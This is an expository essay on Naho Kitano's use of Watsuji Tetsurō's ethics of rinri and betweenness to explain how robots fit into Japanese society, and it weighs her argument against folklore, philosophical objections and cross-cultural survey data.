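# Naho Kitano's Use of Watsuji Tetsurō's Ethics to Place Robots in Society

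## What did Naho Kitano set out to explain, and what does she mean by rinri?

Naho Kitano is a Japanese social scientist and robotics entrepreneur. In *‘Rinri’*, her 2006 article in the *International Review of Information Ethics*, she set out to explain why robots seemed to fit into Japanese society so easily. She argued that people in Japan grow up believing that objects can have spirits and that ethics, or *rinri*, begins from a person's place among other people, though they rarely put these beliefs into words. She drew on the philosophy of rinri developed by Watsuji Tetsurō (1889–1960), who held that a human being is both an individual and a set of relations. She then asked what his notion of "betweenness" could mean when one party is a robot.

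Kitano wrote the article at the Graduate School of Social Sciences of Waseda University in Tokyo. By her own account, she also took part in a few government robot projects, including work on rescue robots. VPRO's *The Human Robot*, a Dutch television documentary, presents her as the head of a company that designs "snake robots" to look for people in collapsed buildings. In a separate interview, VPRO's *Robotethiek & betweenness*, she used rinri and betweenness to explain how Japanese people relate to robots.

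Kitano's 2005 paper, which compares how Japan and the West accept robots, answered a complaint from Europe. In the account of her paper in Okamoto (2013), *日本におけるロボット倫理学* ("Robot Ethics in Japan"), a European roboticist had said that Japan was among the best countries in robotics, but that its researchers had no adequate opinion on the ethical problems of their work, and that this was Japan's failing. In 2004, roboticists and humanities scholars had met in Sanremo, Italy, to found an applied ethics of robots. Gianmarco Veruggio, who chaired the meeting, recalls in Veruggio and Operto (2010), *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, that he named the new field "roboethics". Atsuo Takanishi, a robot engineer at Waseda, remembers that it was the Europeans there who argued that the world needed such an ethics.

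Kitano replied that the difference was social, cultural and industrial, not a failing. Japan had received Western technology in the Meiji era (1868–1912) as enlightenment, and had developed no movement like England's machine-breaking Luddites. Its children grew up with friendly robots in comics and cartoons such as *Astro Boy* and *Doraemon*, while Europe had Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which the robots rise against their makers. Its postwar industry had created the world's largest market for industrial robots, nearly three times the size of the American or German market.

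None of these is a claim about what ethics is. Kitano added one in 2006 and returned to it in a 2007 robotics workshop paper, *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, which covers much of the same material. Wright (2021) summarises the workshop paper and reports an assumption that Kitano found in Japanese culture, that designers will make robots keep to society's values anyway, so nobody needs to discuss the matter at length.

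### A robot policy without a philosophical debate

Japan had good reason to discuss the place of robots in society. Honda showed its walking humanoid P2 in 1996, and Sony began selling the robot dog AIBO in 1999. In 2004 a panel of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published a report on a society in 2025 where people and robots would live side by side. Okamoto lists its aims as making up for the shortage of workers in an ageing country, responding to large disasters and keeping public order, and giving people a less pressured life. Kitano describes a plan in roughly three stages to get robots technically and socially ready for work in homes and public places. The ministry estimated that the robot industry could grow into a 6.2 trillion yen market in the last stage, from 2015 to 2025.

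Kitano was struck by how little philosophy accompanied the funding for robots in Japan. She thought Japan was unlikely to debate "what robots are and what humans are" as much as the West does. As a Western example, she cites José Galván, a Catholic priest and philosopher, who argues that free will separates humans from humanoid robots and that no humanoid can ever substitute for an act of free will. She hardly ever had occasion to raise ethical questions in the government projects she worked on, yet people seemed to welcome robots. She looked for the reason in Japanese customs of human relationship, which she thought were hard for people in Japan to notice because they take them for granted.

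Japanese philosophers had discussed robot ethics more than Kitano suggests. Okamoto's survey goes back to 1971, when Yoshida Natsuhiko published a book on the philosophy of robots. Kurosaki Masao argued in 1998 that the only ethics needed was one for the people who make and use robots, and Shibata Masayoshi asked in 2001 how a robot could come to judge good and bad. Nakada (2019), in *Robots seen from the perspectives of Japanese culture, philosophy, ethics and aida*, describes as superficial the common view that Japan's ethical discussion of robots is poor. Still, probably little of what the philosophers wrote reached the engineers Kitano worked among.

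She saw nothing bad in this, but others have since been more concerned. Honda (2022), in *From Engineering Ethics to Robot Ethics*, says that Japan has fallen behind other developed countries in robot development since 2005, partly because it was slow to examine ethical issues. Murakami (2025), in *<Kijin Ba>'s <Rinri> and Social Responsibility*, thinks that the lack of an ethical code of conduct endangers the future of the "robot superpower".

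### Spirits in tools

Kitano's first premise is animism, the traditional belief that the sun, the moon, mountains and trees each have a spirit or god. The belief later spread to tools. She relies on the historian of science Yoshida Mitsukuni, who wrote in 1985 that a tool made of natural material already has a spirit, which comes alive when someone first uses the tool. Because tools are companions in life and labour, people often name them. In pre-modern Japan, owners often marked a tool with their own name and the date of first use. Kitano interprets that date as the day the tool took on its own spiritual existence, identified with its owner.

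Kitano finds that this belief survives in present-day customs. When long-used tools break, people take them to a temple or shrine to be burned, and some drive their cars to a shrine at New Year to pray against accidents. In December 2005, the company Tmsuk took Kiyomori, a humanoid robot it had developed with Takanishi's laboratory at Waseda, to the Munakata Taisha shrine and prayed for robot safety and the success of the robot industry. Kitano warns against confusing the spirit in these customs with the independent mind of a robot in Western science fiction. The spirit she means develops through long service and close attachment to an owner.

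Kureha (2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), counts Kitano among the proponents of what he calls techno-animism. He distinguishes believing that an object has a soul from being friendly towards it, two things that the proponents tend to conflate. The surveys he reviews give Kitano some support on the belief, since Japanese students agreed more often than European or American students that things can have souls. They mostly contradict her on friendliness. Americans had the most positive attitude to robots in an online comparison of seven countries, and Japanese and European students were equally positive in another comparison. Japanese university teachers did give warmer answers than American ones on a questionnaire, but a test of automatic associations showed no difference between the two groups.

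Folklore also complicates Kitano's claim that the spirits of everyday tools live in harmony with people. Kureha points to the *tsukumogami*, old tools in Japanese legend that acquire a spirit and sometimes turn on human beings. A spirit alone therefore doesn't guarantee harmony, which must also depend on some understanding of how those who live together ought to behave. In Kitano's account, rinri provides this understanding.

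### From "ethics" to rinri

Rinri is the ordinary Japanese word for ethics, but it became so only in the nineteenth century. When Western ideas came in around the Meiji Restoration of 1868, translators coined new words for some of them, such as those for "society", "philosophy" and "science". In other cases they loaded a foreign idea onto an old word. Kitano follows the fortunes of "ethics" through a dictionary of philosophical translations:

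- In 1870 the philosopher and politician Nishi Amane rendered it as *meikyō-gaku*. Kitano explains this as a study that reveals the essence of a person's existence, so that he may learn his place inside relationships.
- In 1879 it became *dōtoku-gaku*, "the study of morality".
- In 1881 translators settled on rinri, which Japanese already had, and the word has stayed.

*Rinri* is a Confucian word that came into wide use in the Edo period, under Tokugawa rule before the Restoration. Kitano explains it through its two characters. *Rin* indicates a mass of people that keeps order, and *ri* means a reasonable method, or the course to follow. She therefore defines *rinri* as the reasonable way "to form the order and to maintain harmonized human relationships".

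In Kitano's account, a way is reasonable when it fits a person's place among others. People should know their position and status in their relationships and act accordingly, and virtue lies in acts that show this understanding. Her historical model is the samurai. The Tokugawa government used Confucian teaching together with *bushidō*, the warrior's code of absolute loyalty, to secure its rule, and society applauded the retainer who died for his lord. Responsibility was also tied to place, since a person always answered for his conduct as the holder of some role, to the community and even to the universe.

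Kitano holds that people are still expected to know their place and keep to it, though nobody says so. Others condemn those who overstep the limits of their position, and those who do so feel shame. So rinri, as she describes it, includes this duty, the purpose of harmony, and a sanction for people who fail in the duty.

The derivation gives Kitano's argument some support, but less than it seems to. Nishi's version helps her most, because it shows a Japanese scholar using ideas of place and relationship when he first tried to make sense of the English word. The 1879 version contains neither idea. Kitano also lists rinri among the old words whose original meaning changed when they took on a Western idea. If that is right, the two characters are a poor guide to what a Japanese speaker means by the word today. Her case has to rest on how people behave, and she offers one modern example of that.

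### The hostage who apologised

Kōda Shōsei was a 24-year-old backpacker who entered Iraq although the Japanese government had advised its citizens to leave. His kidnappers threatened to behead him within 48 hours unless Japan withdrew its troops, and the government refused at once. Kitano recalls that he pleaded for his life in Japanese and apologised to the government and to society for the trouble he was causing, and that the public condemned him and his family while he was facing death. She writes that after his death his parents apologised to everyone for the trouble and showed no anger at the killers or at the government that had failed to save their son.

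Kitano dates the hostage case to October 2005, a year too late. Koizumi (2004), in *Statement by Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi*, offered the family his condolences on 31 October 2004, and The Japan Times' *Funeral held for slain hostage* reports that the body was found in Baghdad the day before. Wright's summary of Kitano's 2007 paper gives the correct year.

The family did apologise, though the words on record differ slightly from Kitano's. According to The Japan Times' *Family grateful for public support* (2004), they thanked the public and apologised for causing trouble. The newspaper quotes Kōda's brother Maki, who spoke to city officials of "deep gratitude", apologised, and hoped for peace in Iraq. City officials said the father had been unable to speak when the news came. At the funeral, the mother said her son's soul would not come home until there was peace in Iraq.

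The case is partial evidence for rinri. A grieving family treated one member's conduct as something the whole household had to answer for to the public, as Kitano's account of responsibility would predict. We can't tell from their words whether they felt responsible or were giving hostile neighbours what they demanded. Kitano's theory allows for both, since it includes condemnation as well as shame, but only a family that felt responsible would show that people hold rinri as an ethic of their own.

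### Relations, rules and rights

Kitano contrasts rinri with a Western ethics that has a "more subjective and individualistic basis", but she says little more about the Western view. Galván's argument gives some idea of what she has in mind. He starts from free will, a power within the individual agent, whereas rinri derives an agent's duties from its position among others.

Kitano never explicitly contrasts this ethics of relationships with an ethics of rules or rights, but her text gives fair support for the contrast with rights, and less for the contrast with rules. She remarks that Kōda's parents showed no anger at their government, which is worth remarking only if readers might expect them to feel that the state had owed their son protection, however reckless he had been. She also writes that in classical Japan the individual was "inseparable from status", which implies that no one existed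 apart from their social role to hold rights against it.

There is little support for a contrast between Japan and Europe based on rules. "Keep your place" is a strict rule, even though the expectations Kitano describes are unspoken and people learn them by living among others. Okamoto sums up her contrast as the discipline of the community in Japan against the judgement of the individual in Europe, which if anything suggests more rule-following in Japan.

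Kitano writes that bringing robots into the home requires practical discussion of social regulations, "such as ordinances and safety guidelines", and that those who decide on them should take ethical advice. She did not expect rinri to replace law, and she assumed that no ordinance would mention spirits. She claimed that people who believe in a robot's spirit may accept the robot more easily, and that this would make practical guidelines less difficult to prepare.

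Kitano says that neither Japan nor the West is a uniform tradition, and that she uses "the West" only as "a mirror" to reflect Japan. She therefore doesn't need to give an account of Western moral philosophy, and she gives none. But this caveat doesn't cover her claim that the priority of social harmony over the individual is "peculiar to Japanese Ethics", which would be false if other countries share that priority. China is the obvious candidate, since by her own account rinri came out of Confucianism.

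She cites Watsuji to support the claim, introducing him directly after the Kōda case. She takes from him the view that ethics is the study of *ningen*. This is the everyday Japanese word for a human being, and she reads its two characters as "person" and "between".

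## What did Watsuji mean by ningen and betweenness?

Watsuji developed his account of *ningen* in two works. According to Hazama's *Jinrin and Sittlichkeit*, the first, *Ethics as the Study of Ningen*, grew out of a 1931 article and appeared in 1934, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watsuji Tetsurō* gives 1935. His main work, *Rinrigaku* ("Ethics"), followed in three volumes in 1937, 1942 and 1949. The first volume analyses the structure of human existence, the second follows communities from the family up to the state, and the third deals with history and climate. Nagatomo notes in *Watsuji Tetsuro's Rinrigaku* that the English translation covers only about a third of *Rinrigaku*. Sevilla (2014) complains in *Exporting the Ethics of Emptiness* that English-language scholars therefore concentrate too much on the first volume.

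Watsuji's early work was on European individualists, and included books on Nietzsche (1913) and Kierkegaard (1915). In 1927 he went to study in Europe, where he read Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* the year it came out. He argues with that book in much of his ethics.

### Against the isolated individual

Watsuji thought that modern philosophers had mistaken one aspect of human existence for the whole of it. In the translations that Heisig, Kasulis and Maraldo (2011) collect in *Japanese philosophy*, he describes the error as treating ethics "solely as a problem of individual consciousness". He allows that the study of nature can start from a lone observer looking at an object. But a philosopher who starts ethics the same way has only a self that faces nature, so the main ethical problems become the self's independence, its self-control and the satisfaction of its desires. Watsuji argues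 that no one can complete an ethics on this basis, and that philosophers eventually have to bring in the well-being of society or the welfare of humankind.

Watsuji points out that even philosophers who doubt that other people exist write their doubts down for others to read. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, even Robinson Crusoe, the castaway of Daniel Defoe's novel, remains connected to society. He still speaks a language he inherited, builds his shelter and makes his clothes using what he learned in society, and hopes that strangers will rescue him.

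The Crusoe example is good evidence that people become who they are through others, but it doesn't settle where their duties come from. Someone could grant that Crusoe learned to reason from other people and still hold that he now works out what is right by his own reason. Watsuji also needs the claim that virtue, responsibility and obligation make sense only between people, and he bases that claim on his account of betweenness.

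Heidegger was harder to argue against, because he too rejected the idea of an isolated mind. In *Being and Time*, he describes people as already living in a world and using things for some purpose. Watsuji accepted this but thought Heidegger had put tools before people. He objected that a shoemaker makes shoes because other people order them, rather than discovering other people through the shoes. Watsuji also thought Heidegger stressed time and neglected space. A person can reflect alone on the past and on death, but living in space means sharing it with others and using the roads and postal routes that connect them.

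Culbertson (2019), in *The Genuine Possibility of Being-with*, finds Watsuji's criticism partly fair. Heidegger's human being is not simply alone, since he says explicitly that there is no isolated "I" and that a craftsman's work refers to the people it is meant for. But Watsuji is right about the emphasis. Heidegger takes 150 pages to reach the subject of being with others, mentions friendship only twice in passing, and discusses no family relationships. He then spends about 45 pages on how people lose themselves in the crowd.

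### Feeling the cold together

Watsuji had made his own argument for the importance of space in *Fūdo* (1935). The title literally means "wind and earth", and translators render it as "climate" or "milieu". He uses the word to mean the weather and land of a place together with the way of life people have developed there. He introduces the idea by asking what happens when we feel cold.

Watsuji argues that when we feel cold, we feel the coldness of the air itself, and not, as is usually assumed, a sensation produced inside us by air acting on the body from outside. His reason is that nobody knows of the cold before feeling it. When we discover the cold, we are already out in it. Watsuji says "we" is the right word here, because people can greet one another with remarks about the cold only if they feel the same cold. They need this common experience even to notice that a neighbour minds it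 less. People therefore discover themselves in the weather as already related to one another, and Watsuji calls this relation *aidagara*, or betweenness. They also respond to the cold together, with kinds of clothes and houses that earlier generations worked out.

Later in the book, Watsuji sorts cultures into monsoon, desert and pastoral types. Heisig and colleagues call these types "rather impressionistic idealizations" and say that he later abandoned them, but his argument about the cold doesn't depend on them.

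### Four words

In his ethics Watsuji approaches the same idea through the Japanese language. He takes the key words apart, character by character.

The second character of *ningen*, *gen*, means "space" as well as "between". Japanese speakers use *ningen* both for one human being and for people in general. Watsuji contrasts it with *anthropos*, *homo*, "man" and *Mensch*, which in his view refer only to the individual, so that Europeans need other words for society and have ended up with separate sciences of the person and of society. *Ningen* means someone who both lives in society and is an individual within it.

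*Sonzai* ("existence") combines *son*, which means preserving something over time, with *zai*, which means staying in a place. For Watsuji, staying in a place includes staying in one's relationships, so human existence, *ningen sonzai*, is something that people maintain among others, in time and in space. He insists that *sonzai* has nothing to do with the mere "being" of an object.

*Rin*, the first half of *rinri*, means companions. Watsuji explains it through *nakama*, a word for a group of fellows and also for any one of them. *Rin* also means the ways companions deal with each other, as in the five relationships of ancient China: father and son, lord and subject, husband and wife, elder and younger brother, friend and friend. *Ri*, "reason" or "principle", emphasises that these dealings have an order. *Rinri* is therefore the order through which people live as a community. Watsuji adds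 that he does not want to revive ancient Chinese society by using the word.

Watsuji defends the method by saying that no one person creates a language, though everyone uses it as their own. He concludes that words preserve an understanding of life together that people had before anyone theorised about it. This is plausible up to a point, since the make-up of *ningen* is some evidence that Japanese speakers had a way of thinking of the person and the group at once.

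Watsuji's word analyses can't show that his idea of human beings is true everywhere, which is what he claims. The evidence for his theory has to come from actual relationships. The philosopher Tosaka Jun objected that Watsuji was imposing a Japanese view, and an arbitrary etymology, on the world. By the same method, the European words would prove that Europeans are isolated individuals, which Watsuji denies. Hazama also reports that in Watsuji's day *rinri*, the Japanese translation of "ethics", meant the study of the individual's moral conscience, which is nearly the opposite of what Watsuji found in its characters. Sevilla sensibly treats the word analyses as statements of what Watsuji thought ethics was.

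### Parent and child

Watsuji gives the example of a father and son. A man becomes a father only by having a child, so the two aren't father and son before they are related. The man existed before the child did, so the argument strictly concerns only the role. Watsuji extends it to the person by claiming that we always act in some capacity, such as parent, teacher or friend, and that each capacity comes from a relationship.

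But the relationship also depends on the two people. If the son were merely an extension of his father, the father would have nobody to be related to. Watsuji writes that self and other are "absolutely 'other'", yet one in their life together. One can therefore argue from common sense that the members come first, because they form the relationship, or that the relationship comes first, because it makes them its members. Watsuji thinks that each argument is half right and that neither the members nor the relationship has priority.

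Betweenness also differs from the usual philosophical account of attention, in which a mind attends to its object in one direction only. A mother looks at her child as someone who is looking back at her, and this affects how she looks at the child. In *Shedding Dōgen's Light on Betweenness*, Mayeda recalls Watsuji's example of parents who have lost a child. They feel the same grief at the same time, and neither has to work out what the other is feeling.

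Hazama objects that Watsuji takes betweenness as given and never explains how a "we" comes about. For the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, by contrast, people must struggle to achieve mutual recognition. The objection is weak for parent and child, since a baby is born into a relationship it did nothing to establish. It is much stronger for strangers or enemies, who may share very little until they make that effort.

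### The double negation

Watsuji thinks that the individual and the group each exist by negating the other. Take a daughter who grows up in a family:

1. She refuses what the family expects of her and goes her own way. This is the first negation, and through it she becomes an individual. Her independence is independence *from* this family, so she still needs the family in order to be independent of it.
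2. She gives up her separateness and takes her place among others again. This is the second negation, which negates the first. A family or any other group exists only because its members keep doing this.

The movement never ends, because a person can always leave the community again. Culbertson contrasts a community with a body. A hand can't leave the body and become something else, but a wife can leave her husband and a father can leave his children. A community is ethical because its members stay together even though they could leave.

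The movement depends on what Watsuji, following the Buddhist philosopher Nāgārjuna, calls emptiness. He looks for something that belongs to the individual alone, and finds that even bodies and feelings connect people with one another. When he looks for the group, he finds only individuals who restrict their independence. Neither exists by itself, and in this sense both are empty. People and families still exist, but they have no fixed nature of their own, which is why a person can break away from a group and also rejoin it. Mayeda therefore calls emptiness the precondition of the movement, and explains that for Watsuji conduct is ethical when the movement runs freely and unethical when it gets stuck.

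The back-and-forth resembles Hegel's dialectic, in which opposites give rise to a higher unity. But as Kuriyama (2022) explains in *"Dialectic of Emptiness" in Watsuji's Ethics*, Watsuji rejected Hegel's end point, Absolute Spirit, because he thought it couldn't account for human irrationality. Scholars disagree about how Buddhist his ethics is. William LaFleur considered emptiness the centre of Watsuji's thought, while David Dilworth thought the ethics owed more to Confucianism and to Japanese ideas of family and selflessness.

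Nagatomo objects that Watsuji promises to start from everyday facts, though nothing in everyday experience corresponds to emptiness, and that he gives the whole priority over the individual. The first criticism is fair against Watsuji's grander statements, in which emptiness is an "absolute whole" to which everyone returns. It is less fair against his modest claim that persons and groups depend on each other, which anyone can check against their own family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the second criticism, insisting that the theory keeps the two sides in balance. Watsuji does say that neither comes first, but he describes the second negation as a return to one's true home and never describes leaving the group that way. Critics of his theory of the state have emphasized this preference for the group.

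The best evidence for balance is Watsuji's 1935 essay on *renga*, or linked verse, in which several poets take turns adding a verse that must link to the one before. If some of the poets are self-centred, Watsuji writes, the group feels a "distortion" and no group spirit arises. If some lack individuality and merely follow the others' suggestions, there is a "lack of power" and no creative enthusiasm. A good renga needs poets who are fully themselves but give up their self-centredness. Sevilla notes, however, that nobody quarrels in Watsuji's account of renga, and suspects that Watsuji wanted harmony too much. Poets who have chosen to write together are also an easier case for balancing individual and group than a daughter at odds with her family.

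### Trust

If people can always break away, those who stay need some assurance about the future. Watsuji discusses the German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann, who derived trust from the individual. In Hartmann's view, a trustworthy person binds his will when he makes a promise and remains the same person until he keeps it, and society rests on such people. Watsuji objects that someone who breaks a promise also remains the same person, so personal identity can't be the basis of trust. This addresses only part of Hartmann's view, since Hartmann also required the person's intention to stay the same, and a promise-breaker's intention changes.

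Watsuji himself thinks that trust and relationships arise together. To trust someone is to take a stance in advance towards an open future, and people can do this because their relationship already has a past. Even asking a stranger for directions involves trust. Between friends, trust is both a fact and a demand. They wouldn't be friends without some trust, but either could betray it tomorrow, so they have to keep it up. Watsuji thinks all ethics is both a fact and a demand in this way.

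Watsuji calls the right response to trust "truthfulness", by which he means more than stating facts. Sevilla gives the example of a doctor who can harm a patient by choosing the wrong facts to share or the wrong moment to share them. Truthfulness therefore requires different things in different relationships. A parent trusts in what a small child may become and in what a grown child has become, and Watsuji understands filial piety as the child's truthful response to that trust.

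## What place does Kitano's argument give a robot?

Kitano applies Watsuji's ethics to robots in the last part of her 2006 article, which is barely a page long. She asks how a betweenness can form between a human owner and the spirit of a mechanical object. Her answer takes only a few dense sentences, which amount to five steps:

1. Ethics is the study of *ningen*, and therefore of the betweenness of human beings. Kitano takes this from Watsuji and says openly that she is assuming it.
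2. An object in use has a spirit and shares its owner's identity. She supports this with the customs of naming tools, dating them and burning them at temples. The customs are evidence that people believe it, but she doesn't argue that the belief is true.
3. Individual people exist through their relationships and social status, so a robot can belong to an ethical system only if it also exists within human relationships. She infers this from the first step by analogy.
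4. A robot can exist within human relationships, because it shares the identity of an owner who already has a place there. This follows if the second and third steps are right.
5. As long as the owner treats the robot properly, the robot should respect the owner, act in harmony and behave ethically. Kitano states this without argument.

The "should" in the fifth step could mean that the robot has a duty, that people can expect it to behave well, or that its makers ought to build it to do so. Kitano later writes of a Japanese "expectation, or belief, that robots could keep ethical behaviours", which supports the second meaning. But right after the fifth step, she turns to engineering. She argues that owners will feel close to a robot only if they find it easy to use, and she connects this with Japanese research on efficient mechanical and computational functions. The third meaning fits that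 passage better. A robot could have a duty in the full sense only if it could understand that duty, and Kitano never says that robots can.

### The limits Kitano sets

In Kitano's argument, only the human can create the relationship with the robot, and the robot has its identity "only while the owner is using it". The robot's spirit is not the independent mind of a science-fiction robot.

"While using it" could mean a few minutes or many years. In *Robot Companions*, the anthropologist Gygi describes something like the shorter period in the traditional Japanese arts. A sword or a calligraphy brush shares in the personhood of a skilled user and returns to "thinghood" when the user puts it down. Practitioners greet the instrument at the start and end of training to mark the change. If Kitano meant this, a household robot would lose its place in the family whenever someone switched it off. She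 probably means the whole period of service, since she also says that a spirit comes with years of attachment and that people ceremonially burn tools after they break.

These limits help explain how she differs from José Galván, whose argument from free will she cites. As Kitano summarises him, Galván doesn't regard technology as foreign to human nature. He uses the stories of Prometheus and Adam to argue that human beings are "unfinished" and have to work on the material world. Humanoid robots are a product of that work, but they lack the free will that he thinks lets human beings transcend time and space.

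Galván judges a robot by its abilities, while Kitano judges it by its relationship with a user. These views are compatible because a machine without free will can still have a treasured place in a household. But Galván's argument is a problem for Kitano's fifth step. A person who shows respect could have withheld it, and Kitano doesn't explain what respect would be in a machine that has no such choice.

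### Agent, patient or neither?

Philosophers call a being a moral agent if others can hold it to duties, and a moral patient if others can wrong it. A robot isn't a moral agent on Kitano's account. In rinri, people who fail in their duties face condemnation and feel shame, and a robot without a mind of its own can't feel shame. Her talk of a robot's respect makes most sense as a standard people use to judge the robot's behavior.

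Kitano's argument gives little support for calling the robot a moral patient. She expects the owner to treat it properly, but the only reason she gives is that harmonious behaviour should follow. She never says that rough treatment would wrong the robot itself. If a stranger smashed it, her view that the robot shares its owner's identity would suggest that the stranger had wronged the owner.

So the robot has to meet the standards of its role but has no claims of its own. One could call this duties without rights, if "duties" means only those standards. The position is less odd within rinri than it would be elsewhere, since Kitano thinks people in classical Japan were also inseparable from their status. But a samurai, unlike a robot, understood what his lord expected of him.

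Kitano doesn't say who answers for the harm a robot does. She holds that people are responsible as holders of a role, which suggests that the owner would apologise for the robot, much as Kōda's family apologised for him. The makers would also have to answer for the harm if the "should" in her fifth step applies to them. Other people may blame the robot itself. In earlier American experiments, participants blamed a robot more when it failed to sacrifice one person to save several. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* found parallel patterns of blame in Japan and the United States. Kitano's account gives people no reason to blame a machine in this way.

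Two invented cases, neither of them Kitano's, show where her account runs into trouble.

Suppose a widow owns a household robot for eight years, names it and keeps it repaired. She then sells it to a neighbour, who neglects it. A month later the robot knocks over a visitor, who breaks a wrist. On Kitano's account, the widow's relationship with the robot ended with the sale, so the neighbour is answerable to the visitor. This is a sensible first answer, but the accident may have been caused by the neighbour's neglect, a bad repair while the widow owned the robot, or a factory defect, and Kitano offers no way to divide responsibility among those involved.

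The fifth step makes the problem worse because, under it, a robot can be counted on to behave well only if its owner treats it properly. A neglected robot would therefore seem free to behave badly, even towards a visitor who had nothing to do with the neglect. Kitano describes how a robot should behave towards its owner but says very little about anyone else. She could add that a robot gets its place through its owner and should therefore treat guests as the owner ought to treat them. This would fit rinri well, but it isn't in her article.

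A hospital might own a robot that lifts patients, while the manufacturer maintains it and forty nurses operate it in shifts. Kitano writes of "an individual human being (the owner)", but nobody here fits that description. If the robot shares the identity of whoever is using it, its identity changes with every shift. If it shares the identity of its legal owner, its partner is an institution, which can't grow fond of it. An ethics of community might treat the whole ward as the owner, but Kitano would then have to explain how forty people share an identity with one machine. If the robot drops a patient, attributing a spirit to it won't help investigators, who will look at what the nurse, the manager and the manufacturer did.

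Belief in a robot's spirit may also weaken when there are many robots and no one in particular owns them. Gygi cites a report that Japanese factories often held consecration ceremonies for robots in the early 1980s, but stopped the ceremonies as robots became more numerous.

### Capurro's objection

The philosopher Rafael Capurro thinks it is a mistake even to discuss robots as moral agents. In a dialogue with Nakada Makoto (Nakada and Capurro 2013, *An Intercultural Dialogue on Roboethics*), he says that robots are "not a self or a 'who', but a what". In his view, people who talk about a robot's responsibility are dealing with an imaginary problem.

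His reason is that human beings become selves by living with others in a shared world, where they experience esteem, indifference, and fair and unfair treatment. They also know that they were born and will die. A robot has no such experience or awareness. Its memory is "only a set of present stored data", and its so-called morality consists of rules that people have programmed into it. Nakada agrees that robots differ from human beings in this respect.

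Kitano concedes most of Capurro's objection. She doesn't claim that the robot has a mind, and she makes the relationship depend entirely on the human being. Capurro thinks roboethics should ask how people value robots for the life they share with one another, and Kitano could accept that. The two disagree only if her fifth step gives the robot itself a duty, which would treat a "what" as a "who". If the step is about what owners expect and what makers should build, Capurro has little to object to.

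Capurro's distinction is also partly a matter of definition. He says a machine that came to understand the world as people do would no longer be a robot. This protects the claim that no robot is a "who", but it leaves open whether engineers could build a machine that is a "who".

Capurro also agrees with Kitano that robots fit more easily into the Japanese *ba*, or shared place, because Japanese people don't see them as a threat, a claim that surveys can test.

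### Does belief in spirits make robots more welcome?

Kitano claims that belief in spirits explains why robots fit into Japanese society. This can be true only if Japanese people accept robots more readily than others do, and do so partly because of that belief.

The most recent comparison goes against the first condition. Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space*, showed 176 people in Germany and 169 in Japan a picture of a metre-high cleaning robot and described an encounter with it in public. When asked on a seven-point scale whether they would accept such robots in their city, the Germans averaged 5.74 and the Japanese 5.44. Both groups were clearly in favour, and the difference between them is about a fifth of a standard deviation and barely significant (p = .045). The Japanese also reported more fear (2.77 against 2.21) and a stronger sense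 of physical threat (3.27 against 2.52), which is the opposite of what Capurro assumed.

Kitano could reply that a passer-by has no relationship with a street-cleaning robot, and that she expects closeness only between a robot and its owner. That reply is fair, but it would weaken her claim about *social* acceptance, because in a society with many robots people will mostly meet robots that belong to someone else.

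The results of older surveys varied with what the researchers asked. In the best known, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007), Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues questioned 467 people from seven countries. Kureha cites it for the Americans' positive attitude, but the Japanese were also significantly less negative than the Germans and the Chinese about interacting with robots. On emotional contact with robots, the Japanese had the most negative average of all seven countries, though only the difference from Germany was significant. This fits poorly with Kitano's expectation of intimacy. But about half of the participants came from online communities devoted to the robot dog AIBO, so we can't generalize the results to whole countries.

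Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether people in Japan or Britain viewed humanoid robots more negatively. In *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues asked 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan open questions. About 52 per cent of the British expressed no negative feeling about humanoids becoming widespread, compared with 29 per cent of the Japanese. The Japanese were especially worried about harm to people's minds and social lives. In *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK*, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn gave a fixed questionnaire to 100 people in each country in early 2014, and the British were more negative. In the remote-control experiments of *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024), Japanese users also gave more trusting answers than British users on three questionnaire items.

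One result from the open-ended survey supports Kitano in a different way. When Syrdal and colleagues asked what humanoids should not do, 71 per cent of the British answers named work that calls for human qualities, such as caring or making decisions, compared with 41 per cent of the Japanese answers. Most of the other Japanese answers named things that are wrong for anyone to do, such as crime and war. These respondents apparently expected robots to follow the same rules as everybody else, much as Kitano says.

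Ikari, Sato and colleagues came closest to testing the belief itself in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots* (2023). They asked 1,802 Americans and 1,979 Japanese to judge 13 scenes in which someone mistreats a robot, for example by firing a pellet gun at it. The Japanese disapproved more, by about half a standard deviation. Within Japan, people who tended to treat objects as living or humanlike disapproved more than others.

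This is the best evidence for Kitano, but it has limits. People can condemn cruelty to a robot without wanting one in their home, and a correlation doesn't show that the belief causes the disapproval. The measure also combined seeing life in objects with seeing human qualities in them. Nomura and colleagues found no link between religious commitment and attitudes to humanoids, though they measured commitment with only one question. The results of Ikari and colleagues suggest that many Japanese people come close to regarding a robot as a moral patient, which is more than Kitano's argument supports.

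Any difference that exists may have other explanations. *Cultural differences in people's reactions and applications of robots* lists history and exposure to robots alongside religion. Kureha points out that Japanese factory workers in the 1980s may have accepted robots because lifetime employment protected their jobs. He also doubts that friendliness to robots continues an old harmony with nature. He argues that memorial services for whales expressed fear of the animals more than kindness to them, and that people in pre-modern Japan cut down so much forest that treeless landscapes were widespread.

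Šabanović, in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'*, suggests that the influence also runs the other way. In the 1930s, popular images in Japan showed robots as threatening machines from abroad. To make robots acceptable, researchers, government and industry have since presented them as a continuation of Japanese tradition. Kitano's example of the humanoid Kiyomori fits this explanation at least as well as hers, since it was the manufacturer that took the robot to the shrine.

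### How people treat robots and how they should

Some people in Japan relate to robots roughly as Kitano describes. For *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, Gray (2026) interviewed an elderly man in Tokyo who lives with SAKURA, a LOVOT companion robot. He said he "couldn't think of a life without her". When asked whether SAKURA has a heart, he said he feels it, but that it is "the heart that is created by the computer". He is an ambassador for Robot Friendly, a project that gives stickers to shops and cafés where customers may bring their robots. Its founder, Ota Tomomi, calls these customers "Robot Partners" and avoids the word "owners". Gray deliberately studied enthusiasts, so we can't tell from her interviews how common such attachments are.

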